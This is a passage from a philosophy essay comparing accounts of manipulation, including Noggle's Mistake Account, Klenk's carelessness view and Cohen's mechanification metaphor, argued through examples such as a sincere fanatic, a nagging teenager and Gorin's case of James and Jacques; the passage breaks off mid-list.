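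Not all the definitions allow for sincere manipulation. Hanna's word "intentional" applies to the use of nonrational means, so the influencer need not want or even foresee the damage to the target's deliberation. Barnhill's wording does not mention intention. Gorin, however, requires that the influence deliberately fail to track reasons, and Renzo requires that the influencer interfere in order to make the target fall short. On a natural reading, someone who thinks he is helping people respond to their reasons does neither. Gorin and Renzo could then judge by people's real reasons and still conclude that the sincere cult leader is not manipulating anyone, at least where he uses no tactic he knows to be misleading.

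One drawback of allowing unwitting manipulation is that honest mistakes may count as manipulation. Hanna can exclude the scholars who taught the doctrine of the four humours, provided they taught it by rational means. But suppose a hospital sends an aunt the wrong test results for her healthy nephew, and she weeps in front of him so that he will take his supposed illness seriously. She has intentionally used nonrational means to produce a baseless fear, yet it seems harsh to call this manipulation.

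One remedy is to require some fault in the influencer, though not necessarily insincerity. Marcia Baron, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks it is enough that the influencer aims to get other people to do what he wants and is reckless about how he does it. The aunt was not reckless, but a cult leader who dismisses every sign that his doctrine is false probably is. Sunstein makes a similar point about falsehoods: someone who sincerely denies climate change may be reckless or negligent without being a liar. A recklessness test depends on facts about the influencer, but not on his opinion of what is ideal for the target.

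The encyclopedia describes a hypothetical algorithm that tests variations of a platform's notifications and keeps whichever ones best hold users' attention. It might settle on features that we would call manipulative had a person chosen them, though nobody intended the resulting anxiety or craving. Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* starts from the target's side and argues that technology can manipulate people whether or not it has intentions. An objective standard suits this approach, but something has to replace intention, or the handsome man will count as a manipulator too. One candidate is whether the feature was selected for its effect on people, as the notification was and the man's face was not.

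### Four people and the tap water

The three standards can be compared by imagining four people who each try to make someone afraid of the tap water:

- **The knowing liar** sells bottled water. He tells a customer that the town's water is poisonous, though he knows it is clean.
- **The sincere fanatic** believes, against every test result, that the council is poisoning the water. He tells his daughter terrifying stories about it. She has grown up thinking that sensible people ought to be afraid of it. The water is clean.
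- **The liar who happens to speak the truth** also sells bottled water and tells a customer the same lie in another town, where old pipes have filled the water with lead. He has no idea.
- **The well-meaning nudger** is a health officer in the town with the lead pipes. A householder has read her warnings and shrugged them off, so she sends him a picture of a sick child. It frightens him about as much as the danger warrants.

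The two customers and the householder, unlike the daughter, think it is silly to be afraid of tap water. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that a manipulator need only intend a state that is in fact faulty.

| Influencer | Influencer's standard | Target's standard | Objective standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing liar | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Sincere fanatic | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Manipulation |
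| Liar who happens to speak the truth | Manipulation | Manipulation | Failed attempt |
| Well-meaning nudger | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Not manipulation |

The knowing liar's customer counts as a victim by every standard in the table, because the liar and the customer both regard fear of the water as baseless, and they are right. The fanatic and his daughter both think she should be afraid, so only the objective standard counts her as a victim. If manipulators had to intend to cause a state they themselves considered faulty, she would not count as a victim by any standard in the table.

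The liar who happens to speak the truth is the hardest case for an objective account, and Noggle used a similar case to argue for the influencer's standard. A defender of the objective account can reply that the salesman tried to manipulate his customer and failed, much as someone who shoots at an empty bed, thinking his enemy is in it, attempts murder and fails. We can blame this salesman as much as we blame the other one.

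The customer does have a faulty belief, since she thinks the salesman is telling her what he believes. Dunstan makes the related point that when the waiter says the soup is vegan without knowing whether it is, he also implies that he knows. The customer is afraid of the water only because she is wrong about the salesman's honesty, so an objective account can count her as a victim of manipulation even though what he told her about the water is true.

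The health officer is a manipulator only in the householder's own opinion, as long as she frightens him the right amount. If the picture leaves him too frightened to wash his hands, his fear is excessive, and by the objective standard she has manipulated him without meaning to. If she meant to frighten him that much, because nothing less would get him to buy a filter, she is a manipulator by the influencer's standard too.

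### Nudges and the question "worse than what?"

Defenders of nudges often point out that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, and a surgeon has to describe the odds in terms of either survival or death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of Jones, who is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. If he deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes, the fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse him.

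To apply Hanna's definition to a nudge, we have to decide whether it makes people's deliberation worse, and that depends on what we compare it with. If we compare it with perfect deliberation, every cafeteria layout fails, because hardly anyone chooses lunch perfectly. Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, complain that many philosophical accounts overlook how far actual people fall short of the rational ideal. It is better to compare the nudge with how people would have deliberated under the other available arrangements. Moving the salad to where the chips were replaces one arbitrary influence with another, and it may even improve deliberation for diners who care about their health but tend to forget it at lunchtime. The same comparison explains what Jones did wrong, since he could easily have stood in a way that left his rival on the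 train.

Accurate nutrition labels can be harder to judge than the position of the salad. They make health more prominent and taste less so, which probably helps a man with diabetes who has been ignoring his diet but may distort the choices of a ninety-year-old who eats well enough and has few other pleasures. Objective ideals can depend on facts about the target, so the same label can move one diner closer to the ideal and another further away. A government that nudges millions of people will probably have both effects.

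Sunstein's example of a default raises a different problem. A city requires utilities to supply clean energy unless customers opt out, and many customers presumably never think about it. They may form no new attitude at all, and so no faulty belief, desire or emotion, which leaves no grounds for calling the default manipulative under Barnhill's definition. The case looks less clear by Sunstein's own test, since the policy works partly because people do not reflect. He holds, however, that nudges are generally not manipulative and that governments should not adopt those that are.

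Some nudges are also secret. The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, and Dunstan retells one of their examples. Teddy plans to spend the evening online with a bottle of whisky. His worried friends post articles about the dangers of heavy drinking where they know he will see them. He reads the articles and stops drinking for the night. Susser and his colleagues call this manipulation. Dunstan disagrees, because the friends have brought Teddy closer to the ideal.

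An objective account supports Dunstan if the articles are accurate and Teddy had been giving his health too little thought. Renzo's definition does too, because Teddy has done what he had reason to do, and for the right reason. Teddy might still resent his friends for going behind his back, and they may well owe him an apology, but that would not mean they manipulated him.

### Manipulation that benefits its target

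Under Barnhill's clause about self-interest, some influences that leave people with faulty states of mind don't count as manipulation. In her example, the adviser who stirs up the president's grudge against Princeton believes that re-election is in the president's best interests. Spite towards graduates of another university is not an ideal motive, but it gets the president campaigning, and Barnhill does not consider the adviser's influence manipulative.

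Dunstan changes one detail, so that the opponent never went to Princeton and the adviser lies about it. The president feels the same spite and gains the same benefit, but this time the adviser has clearly manipulated him. Dunstan also imagines a heavy smoker who loves conspiracy theories. A friend gets him to quit by claiming that nicotine is a government drug that makes people easier to control. The smoker is better off, but he has still been manipulated. Dunstan concludes that a definition of manipulation should not mention self-interest.

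He reads Barnhill as requiring that manipulation always go against the target's interests, and his examples would refute that requirement. But on her wording, it is enough that the target falls short in a way that is *typically* against the target's interests. Believing lies is typically bad for people, so Barnhill can count both lies as manipulation even though they turned out well.

The looser wording also creates a problem, because a single shortfall can fall under several types. Acting out of spite is typically bad for people, while feeling more motivated to pursue something that would benefit them is typically good. The president in Barnhill's original example does both, so whether the example counts as manipulation depends on which description is used, and her definition does not specify one.

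Cases of justified manipulation count against the clause too. In one version of the story in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner, and Irving manipulates her to keep her from going back. Plausibly, he does the right thing but should have used another method if he had one. The natural explanation is that he manipulated her for her own good. Renzo would add that benevolent manipulators still impose an end on their target. Irving's end is for Tonya to achieve her goal, but he does not leave her free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

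Sunstein gives an example from his own family that is harder to judge. Tests showed that his father had a brain tumour and about a year to live, but his mother told her husband that the doctors had found nothing serious. Sunstein says he does not know whether she was wrong. The lie may have given his father a happier year, or it may have cost him the chance to say goodbye properly. If manipulation had to go against the target's interests, we would need to work out which of these mattered more to him before we could say whether she manipulated him. On an objective account without that requirement, she manipulated him because she lied to him about whether he was dying.

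## Manipulation as inducing a mistake

An account based on faulty beliefs, desires or emotions can easily explain how Sunstein's mother manipulated her husband, because she lied. Nagging is harder to explain this way. When a teenager nags his father into buying him a new phone, the father may have no false beliefs about the phone or about what the boy is trying to do, and his irritation may be entirely fitting. Klenk counts such pressure among the standard examples of manipulation that Noggle's 1996 account fails to cover. In 2020 Noggle proposed a way to cover it.

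### Why one word covers tricks and pressure

Some philosophers start from pressure instead of trickery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an early example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. A patient is not convinced that he should take a drug, but his doctor has made clear that she will be upset if he refuses. He could resist, but it would be awkward, so he takes the drug. Faden and her colleagues call this manipulation. The doctor has done more than persuade the patient but less than force him, which suggests that manipulation is simply a moderate amount of pressure.

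Cohen (2025) argues in *An Elusive Concept* that the amount of pressure cannot distinguish manipulation from coercion. In one of his examples, a gang member threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes. In another, a rich man who likes to toy with people offers you a million dollars for them. You might find the money much harder to resist than the threat, but only the gang member coerces you. According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers who discuss manipulative pressure claim only that some manipulation works through pressure.

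Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition covers both kinds. He holds that people manipulate either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness in the target. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation usually has elements of both deception and coercion. Manipulators often combine them, as when someone exaggerates how much a teenager's friends will despise him if he refuses a cigarette. But the friends can also pressure him without misleading him, and misdirection like a magician's needs no pressure.

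Rudinow's either/or definition does not answer Noggle's question of why people use one word for both. "Manipulative" does not seem to be a word like "bank", which just happens to have two meanings. If a man lies to his wife one day and sulks at her the next, she can call him manipulative both times without feeling that she means something different.

### Giving in as a mistake

Noggle (2020), in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically. In terms of Irving and Tonya, the argument runs roughly as follows:

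1. Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. He attaches a reward to giving in, or a penalty to refusing.
2. If the reward makes giving in her best option, he has offered her a good bargain. If the penalty is so bad that giving in becomes her least bad option, he has coerced her. Either way, it is rational for her to give in.
3. Manipulative pressure is weaker than this. Even when she takes the reward or penalty into account, her own plan is still the better choice.
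4. So if the pressure works, she has chosen the lesser good, by reacting to the reward or penalty more strongly than its size warrants.
5. That is akrasia, which is a mistake. Trickery also induces a mistake, by giving the target a faulty mental state.
6. So manipulation of both kinds is an attempt to get someone to make a mistake.

Suppose that Tonya's plan is better for her than Irving's by 10 points on some scale, and that a week of his sulking would make her 4 points worse off. She should stick to her plan, which is still 6 points better. If she gives in because she can't face the sulking, she makes the kind of mistake Noggle has in mind. If the sulking would instead make her 15 points worse off, she does better to give in. Noggle's second step suggests that Irving has then coerced her, but this seems too strong a word for sulking. Some pressure appears to be strong enough that giving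 in isn't weak-willed, but too weak to amount to coercion, and the main objection to Noggle's theory comes from such cases.

Noggle's 1996 account already used akrasia to explain temptation. In 2020 he added the idea that relief from pressure can tempt people much as bread tempts someone who is fasting. This fits how people often feel after giving in. A father who has bought the phone may well say "I knew I shouldn't have" and be annoyed with himself as well as with his son, whereas someone who hands his wallet to an armed robber is usually annoyed only with the robber.

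Michael Cholbi has suggested that persistence could have this effect through "ego depletion", in which self-control runs down with use. He argues that manipulators can wear people down until they form intentions that do not reflect their considered values. Large attempts to replicate the experiments behind ego depletion have found small effects or none, but Noggle needs only the claim that people sometimes give in against their better judgement.

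Trickery and pressure both depend on the target making a mistake, so "mistake" is more than a vaguer word for "trickery or pressure". Othello misreads the facts, while the father understands them but doesn't act on what he knows. Iago's plot would fail if Othello saw the facts as they are, and the boy's nagging would fail if his father did what he thought best. This dependence on a mistake also distinguishes trickery and pressure from coercion and honest argument. A robber, for example, doesn't need his victim to get anything wrong. According to the encyclopedia, Noggle has since suggested that his theory can also be put in terms of tracking reasons. In those terms, Othello is wrong about what his reasons are, and the father knows his reasons but doesn't act on them.

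### An illustration with nagging

Why would anyone choose a lesser good that they recognize as such? One answer is that it comes sooner. Psychologists often describe how people value delayed rewards with a hyperbolic formula:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is what the reward will be worth when it arrives, D is the delay, k measures how impatient the person is, and V is how much the reward attracts him now.

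Suppose the father has decided not to buy the phone. If he holds out for ten days, his son will give up, and the father will have saved his money and shown that nagging doesn't work. He values this at 100. Giving in would bring him some peace immediately, which he values at 40. If k is 0.2 per day, holding out is now worth 100 / (1 + 0.2 × 10), or 33.3. Giving in is worth the full 40, so he gives in.

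Ten days earlier, he would have preferred to hold out. The peace was then ten days away and the benefits of holding out were twenty days away, so giving in was worth 40 / 3, or 13.3, and holding out was worth 100 / 5, or 20. If someone had asked him then, he would have said sincerely that he was going to hold out. With these numbers, his preference changes a little under two days before the moment of choice.

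The nagging works partly because of the shape of the curve. If the father discounted the future by the same percentage every day, moving both rewards ten days further away would shrink them in the same proportion, and his preference would never change. He also has to be impatient enough. With k below 0.15, he would value holding out at more than 40 even in the middle of the nagging, so he wouldn't give in. The same nagging can therefore succeed with one parent by exploiting a weakness that another parent doesn't have.

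However, the father is akratic only if he still believes that holding out is better, 100 against 40, while the discounted values determine what he does. If he now sincerely judges that peace today is worth more than the benefits of holding out, he has changed his mind and is acting on his new judgement. The philosopher Nora Heinzelmann argues that discounting, as philosophers have understood it, is neither necessary nor sufficient for weakness of will, though the two overlap a good deal. In her view, weak-willed behaviour depends on uncertainty about whether or when a good will arrive. This fits nagging fairly well, because a real father wouldn't know that his son would stop on the tenth day.

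If the father has changed his mind, Noggle could still say that the nagging distorted the father's judgement by making a quiet evening seem more important than it is. The mistake would then be a faulty mental state. This reply would save the general claim that manipulation induces mistakes, but not the specific claim that manipulative pressure works only through akrasia.

### The Mistake Account

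Noggle's 2025 book develops this idea into a general theory, the Mistake Account. According to Oxford University Press's description of the book, manipulation "operates by introducing a mistake" into what the target thinks or feels, or into how the target reaches a decision. According to the Journal of Practical Ethics' *Forthcoming Articles & Letters* (2026), Noggle's article *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* discusses the theory's four main elements. The argument of the book also divides conveniently into four claims:

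- Manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake.
- Manipulators induce mistakes by exploiting weaknesses in how people think and choose.
- Manipulation is always presumptively immoral, though extreme situations can justify it.
- It is presumptively immoral because making a mistake is a bad thing.

In 1996 the "levers" were the target's beliefs, desires and emotions, but in the book the psychological levers are the weaknesses that manipulators exploit to cause mistakes. They include biases in thinking and decision-making, the tendency to choose a lesser good when it is available immediately, and the imperfection of human reason. The father's impatience is a lever in this sense.

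Exploiting a bias is not always manipulative. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if told that 90 per cent of patients survive it than if told that 10 per cent die. A surgeon who mentions only the survival rate may be exploiting this bias. But if the operation is the patient's best option and she comes away with an accurate idea of the risk, it is hard to say what mistake he has induced. If she comes away thinking that the operation is practically safe, he has induced a mistake, even if she is right to have the operation. So under the Mistake Account, we cannot judge whether a technique is manipulative just from the fact that it exploits a bias. We also have to know how it affected the person's beliefs, feelings or choice.

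### Why inducing a mistake would be wrong

Calling manipulation presumptively immoral means that it is wrong unless something defeats or outweighs its wrongness. Trickery in games can be defended in the first way. A poker player who bluffs does nothing wrong, because everyone at the table has agreed to play a game that includes bluffing. An interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is does do something wrong, but saving the city outweighs it. If an honest method would have worked as well, he should have used it.

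Noggle explains the presumption by arguing that mistakes are bad, so getting someone to make one is bad too. This has an advantage over explanations based on harm, because it also covers manipulation that may benefit its target, such as the lie Sunstein's mother told her dying husband. It may also have an advantage over explanations based on autonomy. Sarah Buss argues that manipulators usually leave their targets to make their own choices, so autonomy has relatively little to do with why manipulation is wrong. Noggle still uses harm and autonomy to explain why the worst cases are so bad.

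For this explanation to work, a mistake must be bad apart from its consequences. A traveller who misreads a timetable may miss a train that later crashes. He is lucky, but he still tried to read the timetable correctly and failed. If mistakes were bad only when they led to something bad, Noggle's explanation would become one based on harm, and manipulation that happened to turn out well would not be even presumptively wrong. Being wrong about whether you are dying is plausibly bad in itself. It is less obvious that being wrong about whether your host really liked your joke is bad at all. Noggle could say that the second mistake is only very slightly bad, and the flattery that caused it only very slightly wrong.

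The encyclopedia raises the worry that the badness of a mistake may not explain why people often experience manipulation as a violation. Suppose that two strangers send you the wrong way to the station, one by accident and the other for fun. Either way, you make the same mistake and miss your train, but only the second stranger has wronged you in the way that manipulators do. Noggle might compare this with physical injury. A broken leg is equally bad whether someone fell against you or pushed you down the stairs. The badness of the injury explains why people should avoid breaking other people's legs, and the pusher's intention explains why you feel violated.

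This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the manipulator's attitude to the target a large part of what is wrong with manipulation. Renzo can explain the feeling of violation more directly, because he thinks that manipulators use people's capacity to make decisions for purposes of their own. Sophie Gibert, by contrast, argues that manipulation is never wrong just because it is manipulation, but only when it infringes some other right of the target's. Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad.

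### Who decides what counts as a mistake

In 1996, Noggle judged manipulation by the norms and ideals that the influencer endorses, and Werner still describes his account this way. The word "mistake" suggests a different standard, since people do not usually make a mistake just because someone else thinks they have.

Noggle's 2020 description of manipulation as "the attempt to get someone to make a mistake" doesn't settle the question, because an influencer can try to produce a mistaken belief without thinking it is mistaken. He is more definite about pressure. In a passage that Cohen quotes, he says the target responds to an incentive out of proportion to its "actual magnitude", which is presumably not just the size the influencer thinks it has. Akrasia doesn't depend on the influencer's opinion either, because whether Tonya has acted against her own judgement depends on what her judgement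 was, and Irving can be wrong about that.

In the 2025 definition, manipulation "operates by" introducing a mistake, so there has to be an actual mistake. On the most natural reading, the bottled-water salesman who unknowingly tells the truth about the lead does not manipulate his customer through her belief about the water, which is true, although he may manipulate her by making her think he is honest. This reading is closer to an objective standard than the 1996 view. But the definition could still require the influencer to recognize the mistake as one, in which case the sincere fanatic would not be manipulating his daughter. The encyclopedia, which Noggle revised a year after the book came out, lists his 1996 paper with the views that judge by the influencer's standard, but does not say which standard the Mistake Account uses. Neither does the publisher's description of the book or the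 journal's notice of the 2026 article.

Noggle explains the wrongness of manipulation by the badness of mistakes, so his theory seems to need real mistakes. This gives him a strong reason to choose an objective standard. The fanatic's daughter is mistaken to fear clean water, and her terror is bad for her whatever her father thinks. If he had frightened her about water that really was poisonous, while believing it to be clean, her fear would not be a mistake, so the badness of mistakes could not explain why he had wronged her. Noggle could still say that the sincere fanatic does wrong without being fully to blame.

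Even on an objective reading, akrasia and false belief are different kinds of failure. Suppose Tonya is about to lend her savings to a swindler she trusts. Irving nags her until she gives up the idea, though she still thinks the loan is a good investment. She has acted akratically, so on the Mistake Account, Irving manipulated her. But she has avoided losing her savings. If her akrasia is bad, it can only be because she failed to do what she thought best, which is not obviously bad when what she thought best was a disaster.

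### When giving in is the better choice

The most serious objection to Noggle's treatment of pressure is that people often give in because giving in has become the better option. In the phone example, suppose the boy makes life at home so miserable that immediate relief is worth 110 to his father, while holding out is still worth 100 in ten days. The table compares this with the original case and a milder one.

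| Value of relief | Giving in, judged now | Holding out, judged now | Giving in, judged ten days earlier | Holding out, judged ten days earlier | What the father does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 33.3 | 10 | 20 | Holds out |
| 40 | 40 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 20 | Gives in, contrary to his earlier plan |
| 110 | 110 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 20 | Gives in, as he would have planned |

When relief is worth 110, the father would give in even if he didn't discount the future, and he would have made the same choice however far ahead he had planned. His son has put more pressure on him, but the father has not acted against his own judgement. It would be strange if the boy could stop being manipulative simply by nagging harder.

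Cohen presses the objection with an example from Barnhill. You don't want to go on a family camping trip. While you and your partner are discussing it, your partner calls out to ask the children who wants to go, and they cheer. You correctly judge that going on the trip is now better than disappointing them, and you know exactly how your partner has pressured you. Cohen thinks that this is clearly manipulation and that giving in is rational, "even wise".

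One reply is that people in this position often overlook some of the downsides of giving in. The children's disappointment might be over by dinner, while a partner who finds that the trick works will probably use it again. If buying the phone teaches the boy to nag, and this leaves his father worse off by 30 later, giving in is worth only 80 and he should have held out. This reply probably explains many real cases, because the relief is easier to imagine than the next round of nagging. But it can't explain all of them, since we can suppose that the father has thought about the next round and that giving in is still the better option. And if he did overlook it, his mistake was one of belief or attention, which again is not akrasia.

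Noggle could also appeal to the word "attempt" in his 2020 definition. If Irving sulks in the hope that Tonya will overreact, he is trying to get her to make a mistake, even if the friendship matters so much to her that she is right to give in. But many people who use pressure aren't hoping for a mistake. The partner who calls out to the children may expect you to weigh their disappointment sensibly and conclude that you should start packing. The reply is also hard to combine with the 2025 definition, which requires the influence to operate through a mistake.

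In another of Cohen's cases, a friend keeps wavering between two options because she finds decisions difficult. Everyone can see which option is better by her own standards, and it may soon disappear. You rush her until, anxious and irritated, she shouts that she'll take it. She has chosen well, so Cohen concludes that you manipulated her without inducing a mistake. Noggle has a better answer to this case than to the camping trip. If you made her more anxious than the situation warranted, you gave her an unfitting emotion, which he counts as a mistake even though it led to the right choice. If her anxiety was fitting, because she really was about to lose her chance, you seem to have helped her see how urgent the decision was, and it is doubtful that you manipulated her at all.

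Cohen further argues that giving in to pressure is not always a mistake, even when it seems less than optimal. People who live together need to be somewhat easy to sway, partly because others often notice things that they can't explain at the time. He is probably right that this is a good trait, but it can still lead to mistakes, just as it is sensible to trust strangers' directions even though they will sometimes take you to the wrong street. If Tonya gives in because she suspects that Irving knows better, however, she may no longer believe that her own plan is best. If so, this is another case in which pressure works without weakness of will.

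He also doubts that an exaggerated response is what makes pressure manipulative. He says that offering sex may seem manipulative where offering money does not, even if the two incentives are equally strong. If people respond to both offers in the same exaggerated way, Noggle has to treat them alike. Noggle could accept this, and say that a shop is also manipulating people when its "today only" discount gets them to spend money against their better judgement. That is not absurd, but it means his theory will sometimes conflict with people's ordinary reactions.

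### Changing the situation

Noggle's most promising reply to the camping trip is that his theory is about a different kind of manipulation. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) discusses Rudinow's example of a man who wants to spend the night in a psychiatric clinic. The admitting officer turns him away, so he says he will climb a water tower and make such a scene that she will have to admit him. The police talk him down, bring him back to the clinic and recommend that he stay overnight, and she admits him. He has fooled the police into thinking he is suicidal and, without fooling the officer, has left her no real alternative.

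Noggle calls what the man does to the police psychological manipulation and what he does to the officer situational manipulation. Politicians use the situational kind when they attach a "wrecking amendment" to a bill, which makes the bill so unattractive that its own supporters vote against it. The supporters are not making a mistake, since the bill really has become worse. If the Mistake Account covers only psychological manipulation, neither the wrecking amendment nor the camping trip is a counterexample to it. In 1996, as Cohen points out, Noggle had already excluded cases where the manipulator alters the victim's circumstances and not the victim, so he did not invent this restriction to escape the objection.

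But emotional blackmail also changes the target's circumstances. Once Irving has threatened to end their friendship, Tonya can no longer keep both her plan and her friend. Noggle himself remarks in the encyclopedia that such a threat seems at least as direct a way of tampering with someone's psychology as leaving a handkerchief where Othello will draw the wrong conclusion from it. He could classify Irving's threat by how the target responds, as psychological manipulation if it works through weakness of will and as situational manipulation if it makes giving in rational. But then the same threat, made for the same reason, would be a different kind of manipulation depending on how much the target likes Irving.

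Restricting the theory also brings back the puzzle that Noggle wanted it to solve, which was why people use one word for both trickery and pressure. If some pressure works through mistakes and some by changing the situation, we need to know why people call both manipulation. In 2021 Noggle left open whether psychological and situational manipulation are the same phenomenon. The Mistake Account remains a good explanation of how pressure works on people who know that they shouldn't give in, but it doesn't explain everything that people call manipulative pressure.

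Noggle could also decide that ordinary usage is too loose and that pressure which makes giving in rational should be called something else. A woman who pays a blackmailer to keep her secret, for example, may be making the sensible choice, and most people would call what he does extortion, not manipulation. Perhaps we should say the same about Irving when he threatens to end a friendship that Tonya can't bear to lose. But the term "extortion" doesn't fit someone who asks the children whether they would like to go camping.

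## Whether manipulation always involves a mistake

Noggle can set the camping trip aside as a case of changing the target's situation rather than her mind. He could not say this about an influencer who used only good arguments. If such an influencer could still be manipulating someone, then manipulation would not always involve getting the target to make a mistake. Moti Gorin invented an example that seems to show this, and Cohen uses it to argue against the standard definitions.

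### James and Jacques

Jacques is sure that life has no meaning unless God exists, and that he would have no reason to go on living if life had no meaning. He believes in God, so this doesn't trouble him. His cousin James will inherit a large sum when Jacques dies. James finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, intending that he will accept them and kill himself. Jacques thinks the arguments over, accepts them and kills himself.

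James tells no lies and applies no pressure. According to Gorin, James manipulates Jacques even though nothing interferes with Jacques's rational capacities. Gorin attributes this to James's ulterior motive, since James offers good reasons only because of what they will lead to.

Readers who believe in God will say that Jacques ended up with a false belief, so the case won't puzzle them. For the sake of the example, suppose that God does not exist and that James's arguments are sound.

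### Where the mistake might be

Jacques was convinced that life has no meaning without God, but plenty of people who don't believe in God have excellent reasons to go on living, and Jacques probably does too. James didn't give him this conviction, but it was harmless until James took away his belief in God. Jacques then concluded that he had no reason to live, which was false and led him to a disastrous choice. His reasoning was valid, but it relied on a false premise. By an objective standard, therefore, James did induce a mistake. He also kept quiet about the weak point in Jacques's thinking, which any cousin who wished him well would have raised at once.

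We can change the example to remove this mistake. Suppose Jacques is a bishop who rightly believes that a bishop who loses his faith should resign, and James, a less scrupulous clergyman, is next in line for the post. James argues Jacques out of his faith, and Jacques resigns. In this version, all the beliefs that lead Jacques to resign are true, and resigning is the right thing to do. James's motives are still shabby, but it is much less obvious that he has manipulated Jacques. This suggests that Jacques's mistake about the meaning of life did more to make the original case look like manipulation than Gorin allows.

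Jacques may also be wrong about James. He probably assumes that his cousin is interested in the truth, or at least doesn't want him dead. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, points out that keeping people in the dark is different from deceiving them, so if Jacques has never wondered about James's motives, he may be merely ignorant of them. But even if he has a false belief about James, the arguments don't depend on it. Unlike the bottled-water salesman's customer, who has to trust the salesman, Jacques can check each step for himself, and he would still have the arguments if James confessed. The Mistake Account requires the influence to operate through the mistake, and James's influence doesn't operate through a mistake about his motives.

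Klenk gives a milder example, in which a politician wins an election by giving good arguments for protecting the environment, though she doesn't care about it. He considers whether the voters went wrong by acting on an insincere influence, and replies that this comes close to defining manipulation as getting people to break a rule against being manipulated. That is a fair objection to inventing such a rule. But the voters were choosing a person as well as a policy, and a politician who doesn't care about the environment may well neglect it once she is in office. If they expected her to keep working to protect it, they may have been mistaken about something that mattered to their choice.

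### Whether James manipulates Jacques at all

A defender of objective standards could also deny that this is manipulation. James wants his cousin dead and brings about the death for money, which would be monstrous whatever method he used. Suppose a man truthfully tells a violent neighbour where his enemy is hiding, hoping for a murder. We would condemn him just as strongly without feeling the need to say he manipulated the neighbour.

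This fits Sophie Gibert's view that manipulation wrongs people only by infringing some other right of theirs. It means that horror at what James did is poor evidence about what manipulation is. But James may still be a manipulator, since people can do several wrong things at once. Many people find it natural to call him one, because he treats Jacques's beliefs as parts of a mechanism that he can set off. Defenders of both main alternatives to the Mistake Account take that reaction seriously.

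### Manipulation as carelessness

One alternative is to look for the fault in how the influencer chose his method. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, says that someone aims to manipulate a target if and only if two conditions hold:

- He aims to get the target to do, think or feel something by some method.
- He disregards whether that method reveals to the target whatever reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

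An influencer can meet both conditions and still care a good deal about whether the target *has* reasons. A father may know why his daughter should go to bed and still say whatever gets her upstairs fastest. Klenk allows that reasons can be revealed without argument, through a picture or a display of emotion, provided it helps the target respond to reasons that really apply to her.

James seems to meet both conditions. He chose sound arguments because he expected them to work, and would presumably have forged a letter from the Pope if he had thought that more likely to succeed. Klenk can therefore call James a manipulator even if Jacques made no mistake and James never intended to mislead him.

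Klenk's account is most useful when nobody knows whether the target is making a mistake. Klenk imagines Zaire, who works in online marketing and has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision. We can't apply the Mistake Account without knowing whether her doubts, or the weight she gives them, are a mistake, and even Zaire may not know that. We can still apply Klenk's account if we know that the marketers chose the advertisements for their effect and didn't care whether the advertisements helped her see her reasons.

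But whether James counts as a manipulator now depends on what he would have done in other circumstances. A James who was too proud of his intellect to use a bad argument on anyone could want the inheritance just as much and say the same words to Jacques with the same result. Klenk's definition seems not to count him as a manipulator, because he does care whether his method reveals reasons. It seems to exclude the sincere racist too, as long as he thinks his lurid stories show people something they have reason to fear. Klenk's account thus shares the main weakness of the influencer's standard.

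In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk states the idea as a conditional: if the method had not revealed reasons, the influencer would have chosen another. He notices a problem with Mr Spock, the strictly logical character from *Star Trek*. If written proofs are the only way to influence Spock, the method always reveals reasons, so it seems that nobody can manipulate him. Klenk adds a second requirement, that the method would in fact reveal reasons, but this doesn't obviously help, since the proofs meet it too. Taken literally, it also implies that an honest teacher whose explanation leaves the class confused is a manipulator. The 2021 wording handles both cases better because it depends only on what the influencer disregards.

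Klenk's definition also covers much innocent behaviour. The job candidate picks his suit because it will impress, not because it reveals reasons to hire him. Klenk can accept this, because he does not think "manipulation" is a negative term, and he suspects that careless influence is often permissible, for example with small children. But then his definition doesn't explain what the target can complain about.

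In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk proposes that people's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. He supports this theory with a version of *Othello* in which Desdemona really has been unfaithful. Othello's belief is true, but he can still complain about how he came to hold it. Klenk concludes that a manipulated state of mind need not be faulty. This follows only if truth is the only standard for beliefs. A misplaced handkerchief is poor evidence of adultery even if adultery has occurred, so Othello's belief is still faulty by a standard of good evidence.

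### Operating a person like a machine

Cohen thinks it is a mistake to search for a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this idea to Felicia Ackerman, who argued in 1995 that "manipulation" is loosely tied to features such as deceptiveness, pressure and shrewdness, none of which is necessary or sufficient.

Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, begins by observing that people hardly ever offer a bare argument. They also smile, choose their moment and adjust their tone of voice, and usually nobody minds. As these things change by degrees, at some point we start to see the influence as manipulation. According to Cohen, we then see one person operating another like a machine, which he calls "mechanification". Noggle's levers come from the same metaphor, but Noggle uses it to ask where the levers should be set, whereas Cohen thinks the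 concept of manipulation consists in seeing someone at the levers.

The rest of the theory says when the metaphor fits. For Cohen, manipulation is a cluster concept, as many philosophers think "game" is. Some games have winners, some have rules and some are fun, but no one feature belongs to all of them. In the next chapter of his book, Cohen lists ten criteria for manipulation. Two concern the influencer's intention, namely what kind it is and how intense. The others are:

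- getting into the target's head
- exploiting a psychological vulnerability
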